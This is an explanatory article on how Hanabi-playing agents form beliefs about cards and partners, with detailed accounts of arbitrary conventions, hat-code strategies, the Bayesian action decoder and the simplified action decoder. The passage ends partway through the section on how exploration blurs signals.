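# Partner beliefs and arbitrary conventions in Hanabi-playing agents

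## Hints, conventions and beliefs in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. The players build five stacks of cards together and can tell one another about their hands only by using a small supply of hints. Antoine Bauza designed the game, which won the Spiel des Jahres, the main German board-game prize, in 2013. It became a standard test for learning programs after *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark and released the Hanabi Learning Environment, open-source software in which programs can play it.

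Bard and colleagues chose Hanabi because they thought that good play draws on theory of mind, which means explaining what others do by what they believe and intend. As evidence, they pointed to human beginners, who in their very first game hint at playable cards because they realise that the teammate cannot see them. Beginners also play cards they can only half identify, reasoning that nobody would have used a hint on a useless card. Bard and colleagues conceded that this is hard to quantify. Learning agents have since reached high scores too, but a score does not show how an agent achieved it. The agent might work out what its teammate believes, or it might have settled, over a very long training with one partner, on a signalling code that no other player can read.

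### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, facing away from their owner. The team starts with eight information tokens and three lives, and on each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint.

A play succeeds if the card is the next one in its colour's stack, which starts from the 1. Otherwise, the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses a life. Discarding a card removes it from play permanently and regains one information token, but players may not discard while they have all eight. Giving a hint uses one token. The player names a colour or rank that matches at least one card in the partner's hand and points to every matching card, so the partner also learns that the other cards do not match. After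 playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. Finishing a stack also regains a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a third failed play cuts the score to zero. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls this strict scoring. Partial scoring, which much of the early research used, still counts the cards on the stacks after a third failed play. According to Bard and colleagues, the choice of scoring matters little when an agent plays with copies of itself but considerably when unfamiliar agents play together, because they misread each other and lose lives as a result.

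Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards, and four from finished stacks. Identifying the colour and rank of 25 cards one at a time would take 50 hints. Hints that cover several cards at once reduce that number, but 29 is still too few to identify every card the team needs to play.

Players make up the shortfall by considering why a teammate acted, as well as what the action did. Suppose a teammate holds two 1s, a red one that is playable and a yellow one that is not, and hears "red". The hint doesn't give the card's rank, but the teammate can still conclude that the red card is playable, because there would be little reason to mention it otherwise. They may also reason that "1" would have been the natural hint unless one of their other cards were an unplayable 1. Plays and discards carry information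 in the same way. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who has a card marked as playable but keeps it in hand, which can signal that something else is more urgent. Both players see every action, so each can learn something about what the other sees from any choice that depends on it.

### One hint, several beliefs

Some of the information in a hint is true no matter who gives it. If a player's partner points out a card as green, the card is green. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information. It follows from the rules, so a hint given at random would carry just as much of it. If two players have also agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, then "green" means "playable" as well. This extra meaning is a convention, and a player who doesn't know the convention can't infer from the hint that the card is playable.

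Suppose the green stack stands at 1, the partner has just hinted that exactly one of the player's cards is green, and the player can see no other green card anywhere. One of the deck's ten green cards is on the stack, so the hinted card could be any of the other nine: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be played, so on grounded information alone the chance that the card is playable is 2 in 9, or 22%, and playing it would be reckless.

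To get beyond 22% the player has to assume something about how the partner chooses hints. A rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen so far is a policy, and the player's card belief, a probability distribution over the hidden cards, depends on the policy that the player attributes to the partner:

$$P(\text{hidden cards} \mid \text{history}, \text{assumed partner policy})$$

Hu and colleagues write this as $\mathcal{B}_{\pi}(\tau \mid \tau^i) = P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi)$, where $\tau$ is the full course of the game with every card face up, $\tau^i$ is the part player $i$ has observed, and $\pi$ is the policy. They point out that a position has no definite value for a player unless some $\pi$ is assumed, because the policy that led to the position affects which cards the player is likely to hold.

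Suppose the partner gives this hint for 90% of playable green cards and 10% of the others, although a real policy would also depend on the rest of the hand and the table. Each of the two playable candidates then has weight 0.9 and each of the seven others has weight 0.1, so the chance that the card is playable is 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.7), or 72%. If the partner instead uses colour hints mainly to warn against playing, and the two rates are swapped, the chance is 0.2 / (0.2 + 6.3), or about 3%.

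| Hint rate for playable green cards | Hint rate for other green cards | Chance that the card is playable |
|---|---|---|
| the same for both | the same for both | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 72% |
| 10% | 90% | 3% |

The card, the hint and the table are the same in all three rows, and each belief is correct given its assumption. But if a player reads the hint as an invitation to play, with a 72% chance of success, and the partner meant it as a warning, the player will play a card that fails 97 times in 100. A player who ignored the partner's reasons would have seen a 78% risk of failure and kept the card. Misreading a convention can therefore do more damage than having none, and three failed plays bring the score to zero.

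### What makes a convention arbitrary

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), defined a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation where they need to coordinate. Under his definition, everyone conforms to the regularity, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. A convention is arbitrary in that some other regularity would have worked if everyone had expected it, as with driving on the left or on the right.

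On Lewis's account, two people are enough for a convention, so a pair of Hanabi players can have their own. Bard and colleagues found examples among agents they had trained with the same method in separate runs. One agent used colour hints to indicate that its teammate could probably discard their fourth card. Another used the colour of the hint to indicate which card its teammate should play. The rules of Hanabi don't favour either scheme.

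"Hint cards that are playable" is a different sort of regularity because a newcomer could guess it from the aim of the game, even though it too has alternatives. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argued in 2019 that arbitrariness is a matter of degree for this kind of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007, revised 2024), they make it depend on how likely a solution is to emerge and then persist. Their view suits Hanabi, where human players write down and teach conventions of both sorts, and an agent that departs from grounded information is not necessarily using a private code. Fukushima and colleagues caution that when players' cards fail less often than the literal content of the hints predicts, this does not prove that the two players share a convention. Given a fair shuffle and no peeking, it shows that the partner's choices carried extra information,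 but a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards produces the same pattern.

Lewis's definition of convention is hard to apply to trained agents because it requires participants to have expectations about one another, and whether the agents have any is disputed. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected on other grounds that Lewis requires too much self-understanding, since people can follow a linguistic convention while believing that no other language is possible. For Burge, the arbitrariness lies in the situation, whether or not the participants recognize it. With agents, it is safer to use "convention" in this weaker sense, for a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its grounded information, and to leave open whether the agents have expectations about one another.

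### Beliefs about cards and beliefs about partners

The formula above gives a belief about cards. It includes a policy for the partner but does not represent the partner's own view of the game. A partner belief represents what a particular teammate believes, and it can differ from both the facts and one's own card belief.

The green hint shows the same difference for the player who gives it. Suppose the hinted card is a green 4, which the hinting player can see is not playable. The receiver, reading the hint by the 90-and-10 rule, gives the card a 72% chance of being playable. If the hinting player represents the receiver's mistaken estimate, that player has a partner belief and a good reason to choose another hint. But a player could avoid the same mistake without representing the receiver's estimate, simply because similar hints went badly in training.

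People exploit false impressions on purpose in a move called the finesse, which takes at least three players. In the version that Bard and colleagues describe, player a tells player c, "this card is a 2". The card is the red 2, which is not yet playable, but c is likely to take it for the white 2, which is. Player b, whose turn comes before c's, sees the red 2 and foresees the mistake. The only sensible explanation for the hint is that b holds the red 1, probably as the newest card, and should play it at once so that c's 2 becomes playable. One hint token then gets two cards onto the stacks. Player b's belief about b's own card depends on a belief about what c wrongly believes.

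Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) analyse the finesse with formal logic in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*. They remove the colours and give player a a simple strategy, which is to tell c about the 2 if b holds a 1, and otherwise to tell b that b has no 1. If b knows this strategy and sees a give c a hint, b can conclude "I have a 1", because otherwise a would have given the hint to b. If b does not know the strategy, the same hint is compatible with either hand and b learns nothing. b's belief about its own card therefore depends entirely on whether b is right about a's policy.

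To hint safely, however, a must know that b will draw the conclusion, which requires a to know that b knows a's strategy. Sierra Miranda and Studer write these conditions as *ba* (b knows a's strategy) and *aba* (a knows that b knows it), and prove that *ba* can hold without *aba*. In that case, b will correctly infer the 1, but a cannot know this in advance. Learning agents rely on probabilities and on habits that training has rewarded, rather than on the certain knowledge that this logic describes. The case still matters for them because if a gives the hint anyway, it works, and the score is the same as if a had known what b would think.

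### A near-perfect code without a model of anyone's mind

Mathematicians worked out how high a team can score through prior agreement alone before researchers began training agents to play Hanabi. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) borrows an idea from a puzzle about hats. Five people each wear a red or a blue hat, see everyone's hat but their own, and guess their own colours aloud in turn. If they guess at random, half of them are right on average. But they can agree beforehand that the first speaker will say "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" if they see an even number. Each of the other four can then count the blue hats they see, leaving out the first speaker's, and compare the count with the announcement to name their own colour with certainty.

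In five-player Hanabi, where each player has four cards, the hand takes the place of the hat. A fixed list of priorities assigns every hand a number from 0 to 7, where 0 to 3 stand for playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 for discarding those same cards. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers of the four hands in view and keeps the remainder after division by 8. A hint has eight forms if one counts only its recipient (four players) and its type (rank or colour), so each form can stand for one remainder. In the paper's worked example, the four hands have the values 0, 4, 0 and 2, which add up to 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third player on the left.

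All four teammates use that hint, regardless of who receives it. The player whose hand has the value 4 sees hands with the values 0, 0 and 2, subtracts their sum from 6, gets 4, and knows to discard the first card. This instruction does not depend on which colour the hint named or which cards it touched.

The scheme averaged 23.00 points over a million simulated games. A more elaborate version, the information strategy, uses the eight signals to narrow down what a card can be, so that two hints about the same card always identify it unless it has become useless. It averaged 24.68 points and reached a perfect 25 in about three out of four games. Players who used the same rules for choosing actions but cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87.

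Players in these games do not have to estimate what a teammate believes or wants. They decode hints using the visible cards, the agreed code and some subtraction. The information strategy keeps a table of the identities still possible for each card, but the table includes only what all players know. If one player holds the yellow 5, the others can each deduce that they do not hold it, but the table omits this deduction because the holder cannot make it. The table is therefore the same for all players and does not describe any particular teammate's beliefs. It resembles the public belief that a later learning agent, the Bayesian action decoder, computes as a probability distribution.

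The information strategy works much less well with two players. Bard and colleagues tested WTFWThat, a program that adapts the strategy to any number of players. It averaged 24.89 points with five players, 24.83 with four and 24.20 with three, but only 19.45 with two, the lowest two-player score of any agent in their comparison. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) attributes averages above 24 in the four- and five-player games to a code that every teammate can read at once. With only one teammate to read it, most of the gain disappears. The rules also restrict what a code can do. Bouzy's 2017 programs, which combined the hat code with search, averaged 24.92 with five players, but *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) notes that they needed to drop the rule that a hint must touch at least one card.

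Hat codes therefore do not show that two players can get close to 25 by agreement alone, but they do show that agents can score highly without modelling their teammates. There is no obvious reason why a high score should be better evidence of such modelling in two-player games. SmartBot, the best hand-written program in the two-player comparison at 22.99 points, shows the drawback of such agreements. It tracks what is publicly known about each card, assuming that everyone else is also running SmartBot. With a different partner, it can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible identity. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair it with their learning agents, the games ended because SmartBot crashed on moves it assumed nobody would make.

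### Two readings of a trained agent

Learning agents develop conventions without anyone writing them down. They usually do this through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with a fixed set of teammates. Its self-play score is the score it gets with those same partners after training. Researchers repeat the training several times from different random numbers and call each independent run a seed. In cross-play, agents from different runs, usually different seeds of one algorithm, play together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, on the reasoning that if two runs of the same method cannot cooperate with each other, neither is likely to cooperate with a human. Bard and colleagues had already found that agents with self-play scores of 20 or more did far worse when paired with one another.

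An agent may do well in self-play because it represents what its teammate believes and uses this to choose and interpret actions, or because it has learned the same mapping from signals to meanings as its partner.

The two readings predict different results when a competent stranger replaces the partner. An agent with a model of its teammate still knows which cards the stranger can see and what each side has literally learned from the hints so far. If the stranger's hints do not fit the old pattern, the agent can move its estimate back toward the 22% of the green-card example, and after a few games it might learn the new rates. Bard and colleagues designed a test with this in mind, in which an agent gets ten sample games of its future teammates before it joins them. An agent with only a code would keep estimating 72% where the right answer is 3%. Its mistakes would be systematic, and it could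 do worse than a player who relied on grounded information alone.

These expectations are not clear-cut, because both readings can be partly true of the same agent. The formula for card belief includes the partner's policy, which can be an arbitrary code. An agent might apply the formula without error, even to work out what its partner believes, and still fail with a stranger because it assumes the wrong policy. An agent that uses such a code may well keep track of what its partner has been told, since repeating a hint wastes a token. Failure in cross-play is therefore good evidence that an agent depends on a shared code, but much weaker evidence that it has no partner beliefs. Success is also ambiguous, because two agents that use only grounded information can cooperate tolerably at their first meeting without either one modeling what the other thinks.

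## The Bayesian action decoder: an explicit belief computed from actions

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a learning agent that outscored every published program, trained or hand-written, at two-player Hanabi. The Bayesian action decoder, or BAD, calculates explicit beliefs about the hidden cards. After each action, a Bayesian update gives new probabilities for every card in both hands, which a researcher can compare with the real cards. BAD clearly has such beliefs, which is uncertain for most trained agents, but it is unclear whose beliefs they are and what must be true of a teammate for them to be correct.

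A player interpreting a teammate's action faces a regress of beliefs about beliefs. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) gives the example of estimating how likely another player is to play their red 2. This requires guessing how that player decides and what they believe, but their beliefs depend in turn on how they read everyone else's earlier actions. Some methods represent these nested beliefs, but Foerster and colleagues note that this is often computationally intractable. They avoided the nesting by using a single belief shared by all players.

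### A coordinator with only public information

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed the shared belief for teams of controllers, such as those in sensor networks or power grids, that pursue one goal with different information. They imagined a coordinator who knows only the information that all the controllers share. Because good actions also depend on private information, the coordinator chooses a prescription for each controller, which is a rule that assigns an action to every private observation the controller might make. The controller then takes the action assigned to what it actually observed.

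In their smallest example, two controllers both see a common binary signal, each also sees a private one, and each chooses between two actions. Each controller can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and there are 256 pairs of strategies to compare. A coordinator who sees the common signal can treat its two values separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs, so the coordinator needs to compare only 32 pairs in total.

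Nayyar and colleagues proved that the team can carry out any strategy of the coordinator, and a coordinator can reproduce any strategy of the team, at the same expected cost, so the team loses nothing by working this way. Because the coordinator is a single decision-maker, standard methods for one agent with incomplete information apply. It only has to remember one thing about the past, a probability distribution over the hidden facts given the common information. According to *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), researchers had already used variations of the approach in special cases, such as when controllers learn one another's states after a delay. Game theorists arrived at a similar construction, the public belief state, for a different reason. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a game with hidden information has no proper subgames in its original form,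 so they needed another description of it.

Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, point out that the team does not need a real coordinator because each player can carry an identical copy of one. All the copies receive the same public observations, so they issue the same prescriptions.

### Reading an action through a map

BAD applies this idea to a game by dividing its state into public features, which are common knowledge, and private features, which at least one player but not every player can observe. In Hanabi, the stacks, discards, tokens, hints and latest action are public, and the cards in the players' hands are private. The private observation of the player whose turn it is consists of the partner's hand. The public belief is the distribution over the private features given the history of the public ones:

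$$\mathcal{B}_t = P(f^{\text{pri}}_t \mid f^{\text{pub}}_{\le t})$$

Every player can compute it separately and get the same result.

On each turn, the coordinator, which Foerster and colleagues call the public agent, selects a partial policy $\hat\pi$ on the basis of the public belief and the public features. The partial policy is a deterministic map from private observations to actions. In two-player Hanabi, it assigns one action to each hand that the partner might hold. The acting player finds the partner's real hand in the map and takes the action listed there. The partner cannot see that hand but has the same map, and can therefore rule out every hand to which the map assigns a different action:

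$$P(f^a \mid u, \mathcal{B}, f^{\text{pub}}, \hat\pi) \;\propto\; \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(f^a) = u]\; P(f^a \mid \mathcal{B}, f^{\text{pub}})$$

Here $u$ is the action and $f^a$ is the acting player's private observation. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the map assigns $u$ to $f^a$ and 0 otherwise. The hands that remain possible keep their relative probabilities.

The green card from the previous section is playable only if it is a 2. Suppose earlier hints have also identified a red card and a white card in the same hand. Under the map for the partner's next turn, the partner repeats the red hint if the green card is a 2, repeats the white hint if it is a 5, and otherwise discards.

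| Green card | Copies left | Belief before | Action in the map | Belief after "red" | Belief after a discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 22% | discard | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 22% | hint red | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 22% | discard | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 22% | discard | 0% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 11% | hint white | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the discarded card is not green. The repeated hint gives no new grounded information, since the player already knew which card was red, but it raises the chance that the green card is playable from 22% to 100%. The discard lowers that chance to zero, even though it is not a hint. If the map had assigned the red hint to every green card, the same hint would have left the chance at 22%. The new belief therefore depends on the whole map, including the actions the partner would have taken if the cards had been different, which Foerster and colleagues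 call counterfactual actions.

Choosing maps instead of single actions also helps training. A learning agent has to try random actions to find better ones, but random actions reveal little about what the agent has seen, so its partner cannot learn to read them. BAD instead randomizes the choice of map. The players share a random seed before the game, so they all draw the same map, however unusual, and can decode the resulting action exactly.

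The result is a decision problem for one agent, the public belief Markov decision process. Its state is the public belief together with the public features, and its actions are partial policies. The reward for a map is the average over the hands that the public belief allows:

$$r_{\text{BAD}}(s_{\text{BAD}}, \hat\pi) = \sum_{f^{\text{pri}}} \mathcal{B}(f^{\text{pri}})\, r(s, \hat\pi(f^{\text{pri}}))$$

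The next state includes the updated public belief. A map that makes actions informative leads to sharper beliefs and safer plays later, so ordinary reinforcement learning can discover useful signals from the score alone.

### Fitting the calculation to Hanabi

At the start of a two-player game there are about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible joint hands. A player has up to 20 actions (five plays, five discards and ten hints), so the number of possible maps from hands to actions is 20 raised to the number of hands the partner might hold, which is far too many to list. Foerster and colleagues instead trained a neural network that takes the public state and one possible hand and gives a probability for each action. The shared seed then fixes one action per hand. This defines a complete map, but the players need to compute only the entries they use.

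The public belief has to be smaller too. BAD stores a separate distribution for each card position and treats the positions as independent:

$$P(f^{\text{pri}}_t \mid f^{\text{pub}}_{\le t}) \approx \prod_i P(f^{\text{pri}}_t[i] \mid f^{\text{pub}}_{\le t})$$

The calculation for one position starts with the number of copies of each card that are not yet publicly visible, $C(f)$, and a hint mask, $\text{HM}(f[i])$, which is 1 if the hints allow card $f$ in position $i$ and 0 if they do not. Their product, scaled to add up to 1, is the basic or V0 belief. It uses only grounded information, and not all of it. Suppose hints have identified one player's card as the yellow 5, and have shown only that a card in the other player's hand is a 5. The V0 belief still gives the second card a 20% chance of being the yellow 5, because the yellow 5 is neither on the stacks nor in the discard pile.

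The V1 belief corrects this by subtracting from each count the copies that are probably in other positions, and repeating the calculation with the new probabilities:

$$B^{k+1}(f[i]) \propto \Big(C(f) - \sum_{j \ne i} B^k(f[j])\Big) \times \text{HM}(f[i])$$

In the example, the probability of the yellow 5 falls to zero and the other four 5s rise to 25% each. Foerster and colleagues ran 100 such iterations to make the beliefs about different positions consistent with one another. The formula is still approximate, because it averages over possible hands before normalising the probabilities, whereas an exact calculation would normalise first.

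To include what actions reveal, BAD multiplies the right-hand side by a likelihood term, $\mathcal{L}(f[i])$. To update this term, it samples hands from the current belief. For each card that could be in position $i$, it computes the fraction of sampled hands with that card there to which the map assigns the observed action. It multiplies this fraction into the term from earlier turns, so the evidence accumulates over the game. BAD used 3,000 sampled hands for each update in training and 20,000 in the final tests. The belief treats positions as independent, so some sampled hands contain more copies of a card than the deck does. During training, BAD therefore drew five times as many hands as it needed and kept the first 3,000 legal ones. The final V2 belief is 99% this Bayesian belief and 1% the V1 belief, a mixture Foerster and colleagues chose for stability.

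Treating the cards as independent can discard information completely. Suppose each of a player's two newest cards has a 50% chance of being playable, independently of the other, and under the map, the partner hints red only if exactly one of them is. After a red hint, an exact belief would have two equally likely cases left. But each card still has a 50% chance of being playable, so the factorised belief does not change and still gives a 25% chance that both are. If the player then plays one successfully, an exact belief would show that the other was not playable at the time of the hint, but the factorised belief would not.

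Sokota and colleagues found that such approximations hurt performance even in very small games. They compared algorithms on the Tiny Hanabi Suite, six games small enough to solve by brute force. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, solved all six when they applied it to the exact public belief process. Five methods that learn without this process each solved between one and four. BAD cannot solve at least one of the six, which Sokota and colleagues attribute to its approximations.

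### Scores in a toy game and in Hanabi

Foerster and colleagues first tested an exact version of BAD on a toy game. Each of two players privately receives one of two cards. The first player chooses one of three actions, and the second player sees this action before choosing one. According to *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019), the players get 8 points whatever their cards are if both always choose the second of the three actions, but they can get 10 every time if the first player's action reveals that player's card.

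In the toy game, BAD clearly outperformed a standard policy-gradient learner, which makes an action more likely when it leads to reward. Adjusting the counterfactual actions as well as the one taken brought only a minor further gain. However, Hu and Foerster report that BAD averaged about 9.5 points and that a simple learner with no explicit belief, which estimates the value of each player's actions, matched it. These results show that BAD can learn to signal, but not that signalling requires an explicit belief like BAD's.

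For Hanabi, Foerster and colleagues trained agents in parallel in populations of 30, and weaker agents occasionally copied the network weights of stronger ones. They picked the best agent of each type over 10,000 games and tested it on 100,000 more, so the results describe the best agents rather than typical ones. Both baselines were LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory for past events. One received the V0 belief as input and the other the V1 belief, but neither received an explicit belief inferred from its partner's choices. The BAD network had no memory and used the public belief instead.

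| Program | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-written) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network with V0 belief | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent network with V1 belief | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

These are partial scores. The same BAD agent was not trained for strict scoring, but under that rule it averaged 23.92 points, compared with 22.99 for SmartBot and 22.56 for FireFlower.

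The baselines differ only in their belief inputs, so the 0.30 points between them are good evidence that better card counting helps. BAD's further 0.25 points are harder to interpret because BAD infers cards from actions but also explores by sampling shared maps and uses a different network, and the experiment does not separate these changes. Foerster and colleagues concluded that an explicit belief works better than the implicit beliefs of recurrent networks. Hu and Foerster soon reached slightly higher strict scores, 23.96 and 23.97, with the best runs of two recurrent agents that were trained for strict scoring and made no explicit inferences from actions. Only about half of those agents' games were perfect, compared with 58.6% of BAD's.

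### The conventions that BAD learned

Foerster and colleagues found in BAD's games that the agent uses a red or yellow hint to signal that its partner's newest card is playable, whichever cards the hint touches. The partner played that card as its next action in more than 80% of cases. The signal is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. After white and blue hints, the partner discarded its newest card in more than 25% of cases. The agent also sometimes tried to play an unplayable card to pass on information.

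The choice of red and yellow is arbitrary in Lewis's sense, since green and blue would have worked just as well. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours to mean "play your newest card". This suggests that the general scheme suits the game, though agents in one population copy each other's weights and so do not always discover a convention independently.

David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied some of the games and the accompanying beliefs, and Foerster and colleagues published his comments as anecdotal evidence. He found that many of the conventions resembled human ones. The agent often hinted directly at a new card to show that it was playable, and it hinted at older cards that would become playable one step later. A hint that covered several playable cards usually implied an order for playing them. Red and yellow hints tended to mean newest first, and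 direct hints oldest first. Wu noted that the agent could have learned a code that changed with the turn number, but most of what it did was understandable.

One of Wu's examples shows how BAD learns from an action the partner did not take. Players discard their newest card by default, so when that card is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card, the partner almost always warns them at once. If the partner does anything else, the public belief shifts towards the card being safe to lose. When the player also holds a card that both players know is useless, the player will discard that one first, so the warning is less urgent and its absence is only weak evidence. In another game, a discard implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, which was of no immediate use to anyone. Wu considered this kind of incidental information the least human part of the conventions,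 though it was less common than he had expected.

Foerster and colleagues measured how much the conventions contribute by comparing the V0, V1 and V2 beliefs during BAD's games with the true hands. They used cross-entropy, which is lower when a belief gives more probability to the card actually held. V1 did somewhat better than V0, and V2, which includes the inferences from actions, did much better than either. Foerster and colleagues describe the result both as about 40% less uncertainty than with grounded information alone and as about 40% of the information coming from conventions.

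These are different quantities. If a player started with 4 bits of uncertainty about a card, and grounded information reduced it to 2 bits and conventions then reduced it to 1.2, conventions would remove 40% of the uncertainty left after grounded information but provide only 0.8 of the 2.8 bits gained, or 29%. Cross-entropy measures the uncertainty that remains, so the first summary is safer. In either case, the figure covers everything the partner's choices reveal, including both the arbitrary red-and-yellow signal and habits that a newcomer might guess, such as pointing at playable cards.

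### Whose belief it is

Foerster and colleagues relate the update to theory of mind, because people also ask why someone took one action rather than another, and what that reveals about what they know. BAD's inference does have this form, since it infers the cards from an action by considering what the partner would have done if it had seen different cards. The agent then uses the result to choose its next action. An agent that had only memorised "red means play" would not need to compare possible hands in this way.

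The public belief can partly serve as a partner belief. When the acting player sees that the partner's green card is a 4 and the public belief still gives it a 22% chance of being a 2, the network receives both the real card and an estimate of what someone who can't see it would think. This estimate only approximates the partner's own belief because, like the table in the information strategy, the public belief leaves out deductions from cards that their holder cannot see. BAD therefore has no separate record of what a particular teammate believes.

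An agent can also have the estimate and still mislead its partner. In one nearly won game, Wu saw an agent give a hint whose main effect was to move the public belief about a card away from the truth. The partner then needlessly discarded a useful 4. The hinting agent could see the partner's cards, and it could have used the update to work out how the hint would change the public belief. But unlike later agents that use search, BAD doesn't work through the consequences of an action before taking it. It relies on what scored well in training, and Wu suspected that late mistakes like this one lose too few points for training to remove them.

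The accuracy of the public belief depends on the players following the same known policy. The original theory by Nayyar and colleagues already includes this condition, since it defines the distribution relative to the control laws the team has been using. A result by Sierra Miranda and Studer shows how demanding the condition is. In their example, two agents must settle on 0 or 1, and both know that one of them started with 0 and the other with 1. Agent a silently picks the smaller number. The choice becomes common knowledge only if a's strategy is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In BAD, the players meet this condition because they run copies of the same program with the same seed, so neither has to find out anything about the other.

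BAD uses its own policy to model how its partner acts, whoever the partner is. For a partner from outside the same training run, someone would have to supply that partner's policy. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a similar setting, in which a robot and a person each have a private goal and share a public history. The robot needs a model of how the person acts to form a belief about the person's goal.

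In the green-card example, suppose a stranger repeats the red hint when the green card is a 4. BAD's update rules out the 4 and identifies the card as a 2. After the 1% of V1 belief is mixed back in, the true card has a probability of about 0.2%. More hints from the stranger would not raise it much, because the likelihood term for the 4 is now zero and stays zero through later multiplications. Only grounded information could help. BAD cannot infer that the partner may be using a different convention, which is the ordinary reaction to a puzzling hint, because the map is a fixed input to the update, which revises only the belief about the cards. Foerster and colleagues reported BAD's games with itself and left play with people for future work, so their scores do not show how often this would happen.

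*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) studies a version of Hanabi in which the conventions are uncertain. Each of four players has one of two hidden dialects. In one dialect, a colour hint means "play the newest card it touches" and a rank hint means "keep these cards", and in the other the meanings are reversed. Players must give hints in the receiver's dialect, so each needs a belief about the dialect of each of the other three. Teams that gave only hints that were safe in both dialects scored between 11.1 and 13.2 points, compared with 18.3 to 20.0 for teams that knew all the dialects.

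Beaumaster and Schrater introduced mistakes about the dialects at a fixed rate, either independently for each observer of a player or identically for all of them. In games with two or more lives, sharing the mistakes lost the team between 17% and 35% of the benefit it could have gained from knowing the dialects. Between 28% and 36% more of the misread player's critical cards were lost, because no teammate could give the right hint. Beaumaster and Schrater point out that public-belief methods in Hanabi share one inference among all players by design. They did not test BAD itself, and a two-player game has no third player whose independent reading could save a critical card.

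Unlike BAD, one of their programs infers each player's dialect from how that player responds to hints, so it can treat two teammates differently if they use different dialects. The program is given both dialects in advance and only has to identify which one each player uses. Its inferences are also public, so when it is wrong about a player, every teammate is wrong about that player in the same way.

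## The simplified action decoder: conventions without an explicit belief

BAD's calculation takes a lot of computation and relies on expert knowledge of the game. Hu and Foerster left it out of their simplified action decoder, or SAD. A SAD agent follows the game with a recurrent network, and anything it infers from a teammate's choices stays in the network's memory. SAD still learned conventions, and under strict scoring it did slightly better than BAD at two-player Hanabi. Hu and Foerster mainly changed what the agents observe during training.

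### How exploration blurs a signal

In the common epsilon-greedy scheme, a learning agent takes the action it rates highest, called the greedy action, with probability $1-\epsilon$ and explores by picking any action at random with probability $\epsilon$. Foerster and colleagues had already pointed out that this exploration conflicts with communication, and Hu and Foerster used Bayes' rule to show how it affects a teammate's belief.

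Let $B(\tau)$ be the probability that a player gives to a possible course of the game $\tau$ before the partner acts. Let $u^*(\tau)$ be the partner's greedy action in that case, and $|U|$ the number of actions. The partner then takes action $u$ with probability

$$\pi(u \mid \tau) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau) = u] + \frac{\epsilon}{|U|}$$

The second term is the same for every $\tau$, so it carries no information about the cards. If $p$ is the total probability of the cases in which $u$ is the greedy action, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of two beliefs:

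$$P(\tau \mid u) = w\,B(\tau) + (1-w)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau)=u]\,B(\tau)}{p}, \qquad w = \frac{\epsilon/|U|}{(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon/|U|}$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the partner acted at random. If the partner did, the player should keep the old belief $B(\tau)$. Otherwise the player can rule out every case in which the partner would have preferred another action, as BAD does. When $\epsilon$ is 1, $w$ is also 1 and the player learns nothing from the partner's choice.

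In the green-card example, the card has a 22% chance of being a 2, and the partner's greedy action is to repeat the red hint only if it is. With 20 actions and an exploration rate of 10%, $w$ is 0.005 / (0.2 + 0.005), or 2.4%. The hint then raises the chance of a 2 to 98% instead of 100%, which hardly matters. But if the partner reserves a hint for a situation with a prior probability of only 1%, $w$ is 0.005 / (0.009 + 0.005), or 36%, and the player can be only 65% sure of what the hint means.

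| Exploration rate | Belief after a signal for a 22% case | Belief after a signal for a 1% case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 10% | 98% | 65% |
| 50% | 86% | 18% |
| 100% | 22% | 1% |

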